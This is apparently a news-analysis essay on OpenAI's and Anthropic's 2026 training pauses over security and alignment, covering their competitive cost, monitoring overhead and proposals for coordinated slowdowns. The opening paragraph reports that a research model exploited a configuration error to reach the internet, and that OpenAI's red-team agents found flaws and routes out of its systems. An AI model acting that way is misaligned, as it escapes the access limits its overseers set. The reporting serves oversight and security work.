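The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before resuming training. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

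At fivefold annual growth, compute grows by about 5% in the 11 days of the pause. OpenAI nevertheless says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). This is plausible, because researchers lost working time as well as the use of chips. New safeguards can also set a developer back more than the pause that introduced them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If the same overhead applied to all of a developer's compute, it would set the developer back about six weeks at the same growth rate.

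Anthropic's latest delay is the only one of the four that mainly affects pretraining. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it will last until at least January. Amodei writes that no incident caused it and that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's parameters and better alignment. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and at fivefold annual growth, training compute rises by about 20% in that time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, which could slow its progress in methods. Amodei says the delay will continue if security isn't good enough by January.

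In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. A flexible pause is more useful, since two weeks may be enough to fix a security flaw but far too short to solve an alignment problem. But a company can't predict how much time it will lose, which is harder to accept when its lead is only a few months.

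Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's later pauses show that a company may still stop voluntarily, though only for weeks, which is less time than rivals might need to overtake it.

Companies could avoid losing ground by pausing together, but such an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A coordinated slowdown could also benefit the leading companies financially, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that fast growth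 requires, opposes a slowdown. Amodei wants Congress to set the rules, which would bind every leading US developer without an agreement between them. Such a law would not bind developers in China, who he estimates are usually no more than a year behind.
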